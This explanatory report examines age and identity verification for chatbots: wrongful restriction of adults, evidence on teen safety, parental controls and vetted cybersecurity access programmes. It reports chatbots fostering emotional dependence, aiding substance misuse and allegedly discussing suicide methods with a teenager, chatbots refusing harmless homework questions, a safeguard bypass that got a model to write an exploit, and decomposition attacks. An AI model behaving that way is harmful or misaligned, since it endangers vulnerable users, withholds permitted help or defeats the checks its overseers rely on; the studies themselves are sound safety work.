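Some people have no suitable ID document to submit. In a 2021 survey for the UK Cabinet Office, 98% of people had some kind of photo ID, but only 91% had one that was in date and still looked like them. The survey counted older people's bus passes, which a verification company may well refuse. In the United States, a 2023 survey by the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement found that about 9% of adult citizens, nearly 21 million people, had no unexpired driving licence. About 1%, or 2.6 million, had no government photo ID at all. Some people without a licence have a passport or a state ID card, so the share without any valid photo ID is probably between 1% and 9%.

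Companies' own ID rules exclude more people. Anthropic accepts only an original, physical, undamaged and unexpired government photo ID. It refuses scans, temporary paper IDs and mobile driving licences. An American waiting for a renewed licence may have only a paper one. OpenAI also asks for a valid document, though its examples include residency permits and US work authorisation cards.

Anthropic has a reason to refuse expired documents when it verifies identity, because old photographs are harder to match. The case for refusing them is weaker for an age check, since an expired passport still shows the right birth date. Refusing mobile licences is harder to defend, because a digital credential can carry its issuer's signature, unlike a photograph of a plastic card.

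### The way back

How an adult can challenge a decision depends on which check went wrong.

| | ChatGPT classes an adult as a minor | Claude's identity check fails | App store tells Claude the user is under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Email and prompt, if a new prediction moved the account | The check itself fails | A message in the mobile app |
| Proof | Selfie, government ID or both, through Persona | Another attempt, or a different physical ID | A corrected age at Apple or Google |
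| Deadline | None, unless OpenAI sends a separate compulsory notice | None stated | None stated |
| If it works | OpenAI lifts the teen restrictions and stops predicting age | The user is verified | The app should accept the user |
| Human review | None described | A help form, once the attempts run out | None at Anthropic |

The first obstacle at OpenAI is getting an age check. OpenAI's help page warns that age verification "varies by account". Because of a fault in its mobile apps, some people see a "Verify age" option that their account can't use. To find out whether theirs can, they have to sign in through a web browser, open the verification page and see whether Persona's process starts. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes an account ineligible. Its guarantee covers only people moved out of the adult version, so adults whom the system put in the teen version from the start may have no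 way to verify their age. They can't edit their birth date either.

If Persona gets the person's age wrong, the teen restrictions may stay. The help page lists an email address for questions and for objections to age prediction, but it includes no commitment to review the case again or to explain which signals led to the prediction. An adult contesting the prediction may therefore have to guess what those signals were.

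Claude users suspected of being minors verify their age through Yoti. People whom Persona fails to verify can ask Anthropic to review their case, and those who pass but are later banned can appeal to Anthropic's Safeguards team through a separate form. On paper, this is a better route than OpenAI's, though Anthropic gives no time limit for a reply.

Some verification companies already offer human review. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* lists how providers handle uncertain results. IDMission and Unissey can refer them to a person, while Yoti and Persona, the two that chatbot companies use, move the user on to another check. Another check is quicker than human review for someone with a passport, but it doesn't help someone without one.

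EU law may give some users a right to ask for human intervention. Article 22 of the GDPR provides this right for certain decisions that a company makes entirely by automated means, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Losing an account used for work might qualify, but losing access to romantic roleplay probably would not.

### Who has to put it right?

Many of the 85 publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed raised concerns about exclusion. Rights and access was the most common problem, appearing in 52 publications. Most publications also named the parties involved, such as platforms (56) and regulators (51). But none of the records extracted for the review connected any of those parties to a wrongly excluded person or to a remedy. Ma and colleagues call this the accountability gap and consider it the most important open problem in the field.

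They give two reasons why it is hard to close. A service can't tell what evidence lies behind a claim like "under 18", so the user has nothing specific to dispute. And when several organisations share a check, each can blame another. With Claude's app-store block, for example, a parent enters the birth date, Apple or Google passes on the age bracket, and Anthropic shuts the user out but cannot correct a mistake.

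Ma and colleagues want some institution to be obliged to give excluded people an explanation and an appeal. This seems to conflict with rules that require companies to delete age data immediately, but Ma and colleagues suggest that companies delete the face or document and keep a record of how they reached their answer. OpenAI could record, for example, that a selfie-based age estimate on a certain date was below the threshold. A reviewer could then see what went wrong without holding anyone's picture.

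The review is limited as evidence about chatbots because it covers research on children's age checks, and it often could not separate adults from children among the "users" in that research. It also identifies gaps in the research, which may not match gaps in what companies do. For example, Anthropic has an appeal form, but none of these publications describes it. Still, the review found no study of how a refusal affects the person refused, so companies designing appeals have little evidence to guide them.

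### How much does an adult lose?

Defenders of OpenAI's cautious approach can reply that an adult loses little in the restricted version. The account stays open, the chatbot still helps with work, and many adults would not miss the romantic language it drops. If Persona accepts a selfie, the restriction may last only a few minutes.

Some wrongly flagged adults lose more than most. A novelist may need a self-harm scene that the teen version won't write, and a dietitian may need frank answers about extreme dieting. Others object more to verifying their age than to the restriction. One user quoted by TechRadar would cancel their subscription rather than send a selfie. Adults whose accounts aren't eligible for verification have no quick remedy, even if they are willing to prove their age.

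A wrongful restriction can be serious on Claude, because Anthropic disables the whole account. A freelance programmer who keeps a client's project there could lose access the day before a deadline. An age check through Yoti might restore the account in minutes, but a programmer who looks young and has no accepted document could be locked out of the project until someone reads an appeal. Such cases may be rare, but an average over all users would hide them, because thousands of people who lose a few minutes can outweigh one who loses a contract.

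Anthropic could reduce the damage from wrongful restrictions without admitting more minors. It could let suspected minors download their files and past conversations, but not start new chats, while their age is in question. A real minor would gain little, because they have already written or read the material. For employer-provided accounts, Anthropic could also accept the employer's word that the user is an adult.

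## Are children safer when chatbots sort users by age?

Adults give up some privacy, and a few lose access, so that chatbots can treat children differently. This is easier to justify if children end up safer. Much of the pressure for age checks comes from a series of deaths, and courts have so far decided very little about those deaths.

### What the lawsuits have established

Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old in the Florida case against Character.AI and Google, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, settled with the companies, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion services. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide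 within a year.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and do harm in the next. The chat logs record what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't prove whether Adam would have lived without it.

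A suit filed in October 2026 concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It adds that police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, it rules out some explanations but does not prove the one in the complaint.

All four children were at least 13, the minimum age for ChatGPT and, at the time, for Character.AI, so strictly enforcing those limits would not have kept any of them out. Age checks could have helped only if the companies had given teenagers a safer product or raised the minimum age.

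*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October also allege that it collects children's data without properly checking who is a child. Florida sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider similar claims and may disagree. Many of the private suits are now in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

Collections of cases provide little evidence about causes. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which adolescents had a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. But journalists are more likely to report a child's death than an adult's.

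### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. Constantin cites a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media's institute in which 67% of 9-to-17-year-olds had used one. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, named by 40% of all the children surveyed.

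Young people commonly use chatbots for homework and to talk about personal matters. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 37% of tweens and teenagers have discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. According to Common Sense Media (2026), more than half of American teenagers regularly chat with AI companions, and nearly a third find talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to friends. The companion figure depends heavily on how "companion" is defined, because a teenager can use ChatGPT as a companion too.

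In a 2023 government survey, one in five American high school students had considered attempting suicide. A service that most teenagers use will therefore have many suicidal users, even if it makes nobody suicidal. The deaths alone can't show whether chatbots raise the risk, which would require comparing similar teenagers who do and don't use them.

### What recognising a minor changes

Sorting users by age does nothing for a minor whom the service classifies as an adult. For example, ChatGPT left Common Sense Media test accounts in the adult version after testers said they were 13. How much protection misclassified minors miss depends on how much safer the chatbot is for users it identifies as minors.

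Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, measured something close to this. Twelve clinicians wrote or reviewed 106 scenarios, such as a teenager hinting at suicide or asking for a diagnosis. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In half of the conversations, the chatbot also received instructions, based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s, which stated that the user was 13 to 17 and described how to behave. A second model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. A chatbot counted as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so the failure rates below are higher than the share of conversations that went wrong.

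| Type of failure | Without the teen instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding badly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

Knowing the user's age helped most with things the instruction explicitly discouraged. It didn't help with indirect signs of suicide risk, probably because telling a chatbot to care about safety doesn't teach it to notice a hint. In the saved reasoning of several chatbots, Mock and colleagues often found that the chatbot had mentioned a warning sign without treating it as a risk.

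The choice of chatbot mattered even more than the instruction. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time when it wasn't told the user's age, while Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% of the time when it was. A 14-year-old may therefore be safer using GPT-6.1 Sol, even if it mistakes them for an adult, than using Gemini 3.6 Flash with their age correctly identified.

No real teenagers took part in the experiment, and the instruction only approximates what companies use, which may include separate filters. The grading model matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of the cases where they had one, but most of those cases concerned whether a criterion applied at all. Agreement on how good a reply was was weaker and was measured on only 58 cases.

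### Tests on teenagers' accounts

Constantin's testers ran about 2,000 prompts through the consumer version of ChatGPT before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August and about 2,000 afterwards, using accounts that gave ages from 13 to 17. Child psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted pointing the teenager to professional help. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts that gave an age of 13.

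| The reply... | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The share of replies about depression that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while the share for substance use rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also almost stopped asking follow-up questions, such as whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Yet it refused sexual roleplay and generally did not help with self-harm or extreme dieting, and the clinicians judged much of its advice sound. Both before and after the launch, when a tester said friends thought they were talking to ChatGPT too much, it told the tester they didn't have to stop.

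The fall in referrals is worrying, but it doesn't show that the teen version makes ChatGPT less safe. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds. Both rounds also used teenagers' accounts, so they don't show how either version for minors compares with the adult version. Running the same 201 prompts on adult accounts would have shown what sorting by age adds.

When researchers registered a fake 13-year-old in 2025, ChatGPT seemed to ignore the birth date, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. *Fake friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's report on that research, found that 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful. This is the research's most quoted figure, but the responses came through OpenAI's developer interface, so it is weak evidence about accounts that give a minor's age.

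Restrictions can also block harmless questions. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) replayed risky and harmless prompts on a child's ChatGPT account. The current model rarely gave inappropriate answers, but it often refused ordinary questions about anatomy homework, historical texts containing slurs, and how to avoid hackers. Refusals like these give a 15-year-old a reason to look for another chatbot.

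### Where teenagers go instead

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 should have been a good test of where excluded minors go, but there seem to be no published figures on what its younger users did next. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) suggests the service had a relatively young audience before the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the service for comfort, fun and self-discovery, reports that they easily got past its age limits by giving false ages, though the evidence that they still got in was anecdotal, partly from TikTok posts. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, October 2026) reports the company's bankruptcy, which makes a good follow-up study less likely.

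Teenagers who left could easily have found alternatives. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared the policies of six romantic AI platforms. Replika and Nomi said they were for adults and might delete minors' accounts, but described no way of detecting minors.

Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) expect age laws to push some children towards less regulated chatbots. They add in Tech Policy Press that even a separate teen version could do this if teenagers consider it inferior. ChatGPT may lose fewer teenagers than a companion service would, because many use it for homework and can still do so with the restricted version.

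The results of Mock and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many restricted teenagers would have to leave for the restrictions to do more harm than good. The estimate assumes that the failure rate falls from 43.3% to 24.9% for those who stay, and that those who leave move to a chatbot that fails 62.4% of the time, the worst rate in the experiment. Nearly half would then have to leave before the group was worse off on average. If the new chatbot failed every time, about a quarter would be enough. The average treats all failures as equally serious, though, and the teenagers most attached to a companion, who may be the most at risk, are probably the most likely to follow it elsewhere.

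### The case for keeping minors out

The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. Senator Hawley introduced it with fellow Republican Katie Britt and Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy. Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia had testified a month earlier to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. Supporters want a clear ban because they fear harm from the relationship itself rather than from particular forbidden sentences.

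The strongest argument for excluding children is that safeguards may not protect them well enough. Filters can block explicit messages, but lawyers for Mathias Habib's family describe his conversations as philosophical, and they might have passed any filter. The teen instruction in Mock and colleagues' experiment sharply reduced failures on emotional dependence, but many replies improved only to "partly met". Habib's father accepts that AI may help to cure cancer, but asks, "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?"

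OpenAI's answer is mostly about learning. The company says early evaluations of tools like Study Mode show promising gains in student performance. That benefit depends on teenagers using the mode. When Constantin's testers asked for finished homework outside Study Mode, ChatGPT showed a reminder in 91% of 80 attempts and did the work in all of them.

### What exclusion would cost teenagers

The most serious harm from excluding minors from chatbots may be that some lose a source of help. About four in ten American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank with industry funders, argues that chatbots could help some of them, since they are free and available when no trusted adult is. ITIF also expects vague duties to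 prevent "harm" to make companies withhold information about eating disorders, suicide and sexuality from minors, and perhaps from everyone.

A chatbot that misses half of the indirect signs of suicide risk is a poor therapist, but many teenagers would otherwise have no help at all, and none of these tests compares chatbots with that alternative. A gay 15-year-old with hostile parents may get more help from an imperfect chatbot than from anyone at home. Minors who lied to get past a ban would also get the adult version, without any teen protections.

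The downside of age limits depends on what minors lose. The GUARD Act would mainly take away AI companions, while the Youth AI Safety Institute's call to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether would also take away algebra help. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s but has published no estimate of what they would lose. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute receives funding from the makers of some products it tests.

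### Protecting everyone by default

A company can avoid having to recognise minors by giving some protections to every user. If it applied the teen instruction to everyone, teenagers who lied about their age would benefit as much as honest ones, and so would adults. Tech Justice Law also represents Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, apparently both adults, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. A teen version would not have helped them.

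Applying protections to users of all ages works best when adults have little reason to refuse them. Better responses to self-harm are one example. The teen instruction did almost nothing to improve these responses, so the remedy is a better model rather than a better age check. California's SB 243 already requires companion services to have a protocol for suicidal users of any age and to report each year how often they refer people to crisis services. ITIF lists eight other states with similar approaches.

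Applying the same restrictions to everyone works less well for romance, explicit fiction and memory of past conversations, because many adults want these features. It also works less well for daily time limits like California's. Companies could therefore improve crisis responses for everyone and use age checks only for the features adults would miss. Minors who lied about their age would still get those features, but they would lose less protection because the improved crisis responses would still apply to them.

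### Accounts that parents control

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026. According to ITIF, the bill would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and push notifications. It would also fund research into how chatbots affect children's social development. The argument for the bill is that families differ, and parents know better than a company or Congress what their own child can handle.

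The EFF thinks the bill would achieve the opposite. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls it a "one-size-fits-all mandate" for how teenagers get access to AI. The disagreement is partly about whether supervision should be optional. Optional tools let parents decide, but a law that requires teenagers to use supervised accounts also binds parents who would rather let a 16-year-old use a chatbot privately.

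ITIF prefers a device setting that parents can switch on to mark the user as a child. Apps with age-restricted material would have to check for this setting. Adults would not have to prove their age, but apps would treat a child as an adult if the parents never switched the setting on.

Parental controls on ChatGPT have been easy to avoid. Teenagers choose whether to link their account to a parent's, and they can unlink it at any time. Constantin's testers got around Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, by changing the phone's time zone, and around Study Hours by deleting a prefix from the message. Torney and Radesky say that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. A law could make the controls harder to remove, but it would still require a way to recognise children who signed up as adults.

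Alerts to parents have been unreliable as well. Constantin's testers opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI later said that alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked. That explains only some of the failures, because some accounts had been linked for longer. Longer testing on other accounts produced four alerts, one of them three days late. Ersoz and colleagues got occasional alerts about physical harm, pornography and health, but none about fraud, hate speech, malware or privacy violations.

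More reliable alerts would create a different risk. One character played by Constantin's testers, a 14-year-old girl, told ChatGPT that her abusive father would kill her if it contacted him. Mock and colleagues note that many teenagers already fear their parents will find out if they tell a professional about self-harm. If they came to expect the same from a chatbot, some would stop mentioning self-harm to it. A trained reviewer could check each alert before sending it and contact someone other than the parents when the danger is at home, but the reviewer would have to read a child's most private conversations.

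## How do identity checks limit access to dangerous capabilities?

Age checks do little to stop people from using a chatbot to attack others, because most people capable of a serious attack are adults. Trusted access programmes, which base access on a user's identity and work, are most developed in cybersecurity, where OpenAI and Anthropic each run one.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

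Security testers who find a flaw in a client's software often prove it is real by writing code that exploits it. Someone planning a break-in needs the same code. Anthropic calls such requests high-risk dual use and separates them from requests that come almost entirely from attackers, such as writing ransomware. It blocks both by default but can lift the block on dual-use work for vetted users.

Attackers can also avoid asking anything that looks harmful. Wybitul describes decomposition attacks, in which someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system splits the problem into ordinary-looking questions, such as the one about viral surface proteins.

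Wybitul proposes sorting a model's replies into categories and requiring a different check for each. In the paper's example, anyone can read basic biology, gene-editing protocols require an ID check, and only the riskiest topics require a biosafety certificate. An ID check costs less than $2 per person and mainly leaves a record for investigators, which may deter some attackers. A certificate is stronger evidence because an authority has already trusted its holder with dangerous material.

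Wybitul argues that where chatbots now refuse to answer, identity checks can only help, since legitimate users can either accept the refusal as before or verify themselves. That is true for those users, but the public stays as safe as before only if attackers fail the check. An attacker with a genuine passport could pass it and get an answer that a blanket refusal would have withheld.

Verification adds a burden to asking questions that chatbots already answer. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. A similar rule for cybersecurity would probably affect far more, because security questions overlap with ordinary programming questions.

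*BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for measuring which biology requests models refuse, lists shared credentials, spoofing, uneven oversight and the difficulty of verifying intent as obstacles to tiered access. It recommends restricting material on the most dangerous pathogens even for verified researchers.

### From an API check to Daybreak

OpenAI's first check of this kind, in 2025, required organisations to verify their identity before using its newest models through the API, the interface that connects other companies' software to the models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the research firm Forrester expected developers to need a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belonged to the organisation. Forrester thought OpenAI wanted to link real people to harmful prompts, but also to enforce usage limits and protect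 its models from theft. The check probably served commercial purposes as well as safety.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme then tied ID checks to cybersecurity capabilities. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes three routes into it: an ID check for individuals doing high-risk security work, a path for companies, and an invitation-only track for researchers who needed more permissive models. OpenAI later reported expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

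The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products that OpenAI launched in May 2026. Its two tiers, Blue and Red, date from 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The table shows what OpenAI offered at the end of November.

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
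| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code | Malware analysis, incident response, assessing reported flaws | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised security models | No | No | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

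To apply for Blue, an individual must first pay for a plan, turn on stricter account security and register a physical security key. They can then start the identity check, which includes a government ID, bank-style know-your-customer checks, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update. OpenAI also weighs the intended use, so passing every step doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users still get standard refusals until someone enables Daybreak for the request.

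Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, but OpenAI has no obvious way to confirm that permission from the conversation. A verified tester could attack a former client with requests that look like ordinary work.

### What the hardware key adds

A passkey replaces a password with two linked cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key, and the user's device uses the private key to sign a random challenge at each login. The signature works only for the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a phone or password manager. For Daybreak, however, OpenAI requires at least one passkey that never leaves a physical security key.

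In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* that individuals using its most permissive security models would need phishing-resistant logins from 1 June. In July it tightened the requirement to a hardware key from 1 September, and it later extended the deadline for existing members to 1 October.

The hardware key protects against the theft of accounts whose owners have already passed the ID check. If a programme had 5,000 verified members and thieves took over 1% of their accounts each year, they would gain control of 50 accounts belonging to people OpenAI had vetted. A key should prevent most thefts that rely on phishing, but it doesn't stop malware on a computer where the owner has already logged in, or an owner who lends someone the key.

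The rule also makes accounts harder to recover, because Advanced Account Security disables passwords and recovery by email or text message. OpenAI warns that someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a small group of mostly large companies through Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months later, after initially judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

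On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies) to block dangerous security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Whether those requests were answered therefore depended largely on who made them.

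Since October, a wider range of users can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work allowed | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Penetration testing and exploit development | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
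| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic's Defense tier gives independent researchers its strongest models with some safeguards relaxed, while OpenAI's Blue tier keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for them. Anthropic's programme relaxes only the security safeguards, so members who ask about biological viruses face the same biology filters as other users.

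Individual applicants go through Claude's usual identity check with Persona. Organisations also provide a legal name, an address and a registration number. For the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without established credentials needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent client work. These requirements are closer to Wybitul's idea of a certificate than to a plain ID check.

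Anthropic uses the same check outside the programme for what it calls "a few use cases". It doesn't list the capabilities that trigger the check, so people can't tell in advance which requests will require a passport.

### The order to cut off foreign nationals

Three days after the June release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the letter came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export control powers of this kind.

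The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several could identify the same flaws and that all of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, a foreign attacker could get elsewhere almost everything the order withheld.

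Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. The dispute ended without a requirement to sort ordinary users by nationality.

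### Why a name or an age doesn't prove nationality

None of the age or identity checks described so far would have been enough to enforce the order, because a name and birth date don't show citizenship. Most American driving licences don't either, since foreigners on visas can also hold them, as Gizmodo points out.

A passport is better evidence, but it shows only one nationality, so someone who presents a French passport may also be a US citizen. Many Americans also have no passport. An IP address wouldn't have helped, since it gives a rough location at best and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

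Business accounts would have been even harder to check. A company that builds Fable into its own software has employees and customers whom Anthropic doesn't deal with directly, so someone would have to establish the nationality of each. Even for individual accounts, verifying 100 million people would cost $200 million at Wybitul's upper figure of $2 a check. People without a suitable document would need another way to prove their citizenship.

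When Anthropic vets organisations for its cybersecurity programme, it considers the legal environment of the country where an applicant operates, the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant's main customers are military, intelligence or police bodies. These factors are more relevant to misuse than an employee's nationality, but they give Anthropic wide discretion, and a capable security firm may be unable to change its country's laws.

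### Where the checks help and where they fail

Identity checks are best at deterring people whom the police can reach. A student who has shown a passport may hesitate to ask a chatbot for an exploit to use in a personal quarrel. A foreign intelligence officer has much less to fear from a record held by a company in California, and can probably obtain convincing false documents.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes hosted access with identity checks, logging and revocation for its most capable category of AI, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. Logging and revocation depend on the identity checks. Without them, a log may lead only to a throwaway email address, and a ban may last only until the user opens another account.

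Both companies' logs may have gaps. Anthropic requires members to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption can use the programme without retention. OpenAI treats zero data retention as a separate arrangement, although GPT-6 Cyber customers who have it must set up a form of private safety processing. A bank may have good reasons not to leave details of its security weaknesses on another company's server, but that leaves less evidence if an employee misuses the model.

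Revoking a user's access stops future use, but it can't retrieve an exploit that someone has already copied. In cybersecurity, the software's maker can still patch the flaw. There is no equivalent fix for a published method of making a pathogen more dangerous, so getting the first check right matters much more in biology.

Insiders can pass an identity check honestly and misuse the model later. To limit the damage, Anthropic caps the number of users in its two higher tiers and requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. It doesn't list the background check or device requirement for the Defense tier. Anyone who steals an API key can also use the account it belongs to. Defense members' keys must currently expire within seven days, and the tier will no longer allow API keys from 15 December 2026.

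Checks on one company's users also achieve little if attackers can get the same capability from an open-weight model, which they can run without an account. Kimi K2.7's performance in Anthropic's tests suggests that this was already true of the flaws in the Amazon report, though not necessarily of everything Mythos could do. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos. An identity check may therefore give defenders time to find and patch flaws before attackers get similar tools.

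In biology, identity can be checked at the DNA supplier as well as at the chatbot. Someone who wants to build a virus usually has to order DNA, and the supplier can verify the customer and screen the order. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that buyers can evade screening by splitting an order or using AI to redesign the sequence, and that no binding system requires verification for either DNA synthesis or access to models.

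### What happened when only some defenders had access

The best evidence on restricted access comes from Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used publicly disclosed software flaws to compare firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that didn't. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

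Disclosing a flaw can show attackers where to look, so a sudden rise in disclosures could have been dangerous. Mosk found no evidence that it was. The number of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure didn't change, while the share exploited fell by about two thirds. The number is the more useful result, because if disclosures rise to two and a half times their previous level and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls by 60% without attackers becoming any less successful.

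The study doesn't isolate the effect of identity checks. Anthropic chose a small group of firms for Glasswing, which is very different from admitting thousands of individuals who have shown an ID. The comparison firms operate in different countries, and their outcomes may have differed even without Glasswing. The study also can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, which might have helped more defenders and more attackers.

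This also affected outside researchers, many of whom earn money through bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. These researchers reported about half as many flaws in the code of firms with Mythos Preview, and more in other firms' code. They stayed in the market, but the firms that used to pay them now had the most capable tool.

### Small firms and foreign defenders

Restricted access can leave a defender dependent on another company's judgement or another government's policy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a country whose adversaries attack with frontier models while its defenders can't get equivalent tools because of price, infrastructure or a foreign export decision. The June order briefly created much of this problem for Anthropic's customers abroad, although the company's older models remained available.

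OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region. Rejected applicants can sometimes try again, but support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes the checks harder for attackers to evade, but it also means an honest researcher can't tell whether they were rejected for a blurred passport or for their country.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer financial help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for people protecting essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $35 million in Claude credits to help secure open-source software. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries* that OpenAI users in places such as Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico can now buy the partnership's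 security keys. These measures don't help applicants whose region or documents OpenAI doesn't accept.

Neither company's help pages give the number of applications, rejections or later revocations, so it is difficult to say how often the programmes reject the wrong people. According to these pages, OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected individuals and asked them to apply again. It didn't say whether the fault had let in people who should have been refused, or how many accounts were involved.

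Wybitul recommends manual approval for legitimate researchers who can't get the usual credentials. Anthropic's programme partly accommodates such applicants by letting a small testing firm submit client references instead of an accreditation. OpenAI could similarly let a known university or security organisation vouch for a researcher whose documents fail the company's automated check.

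## What does account history reveal, and do bans hold?

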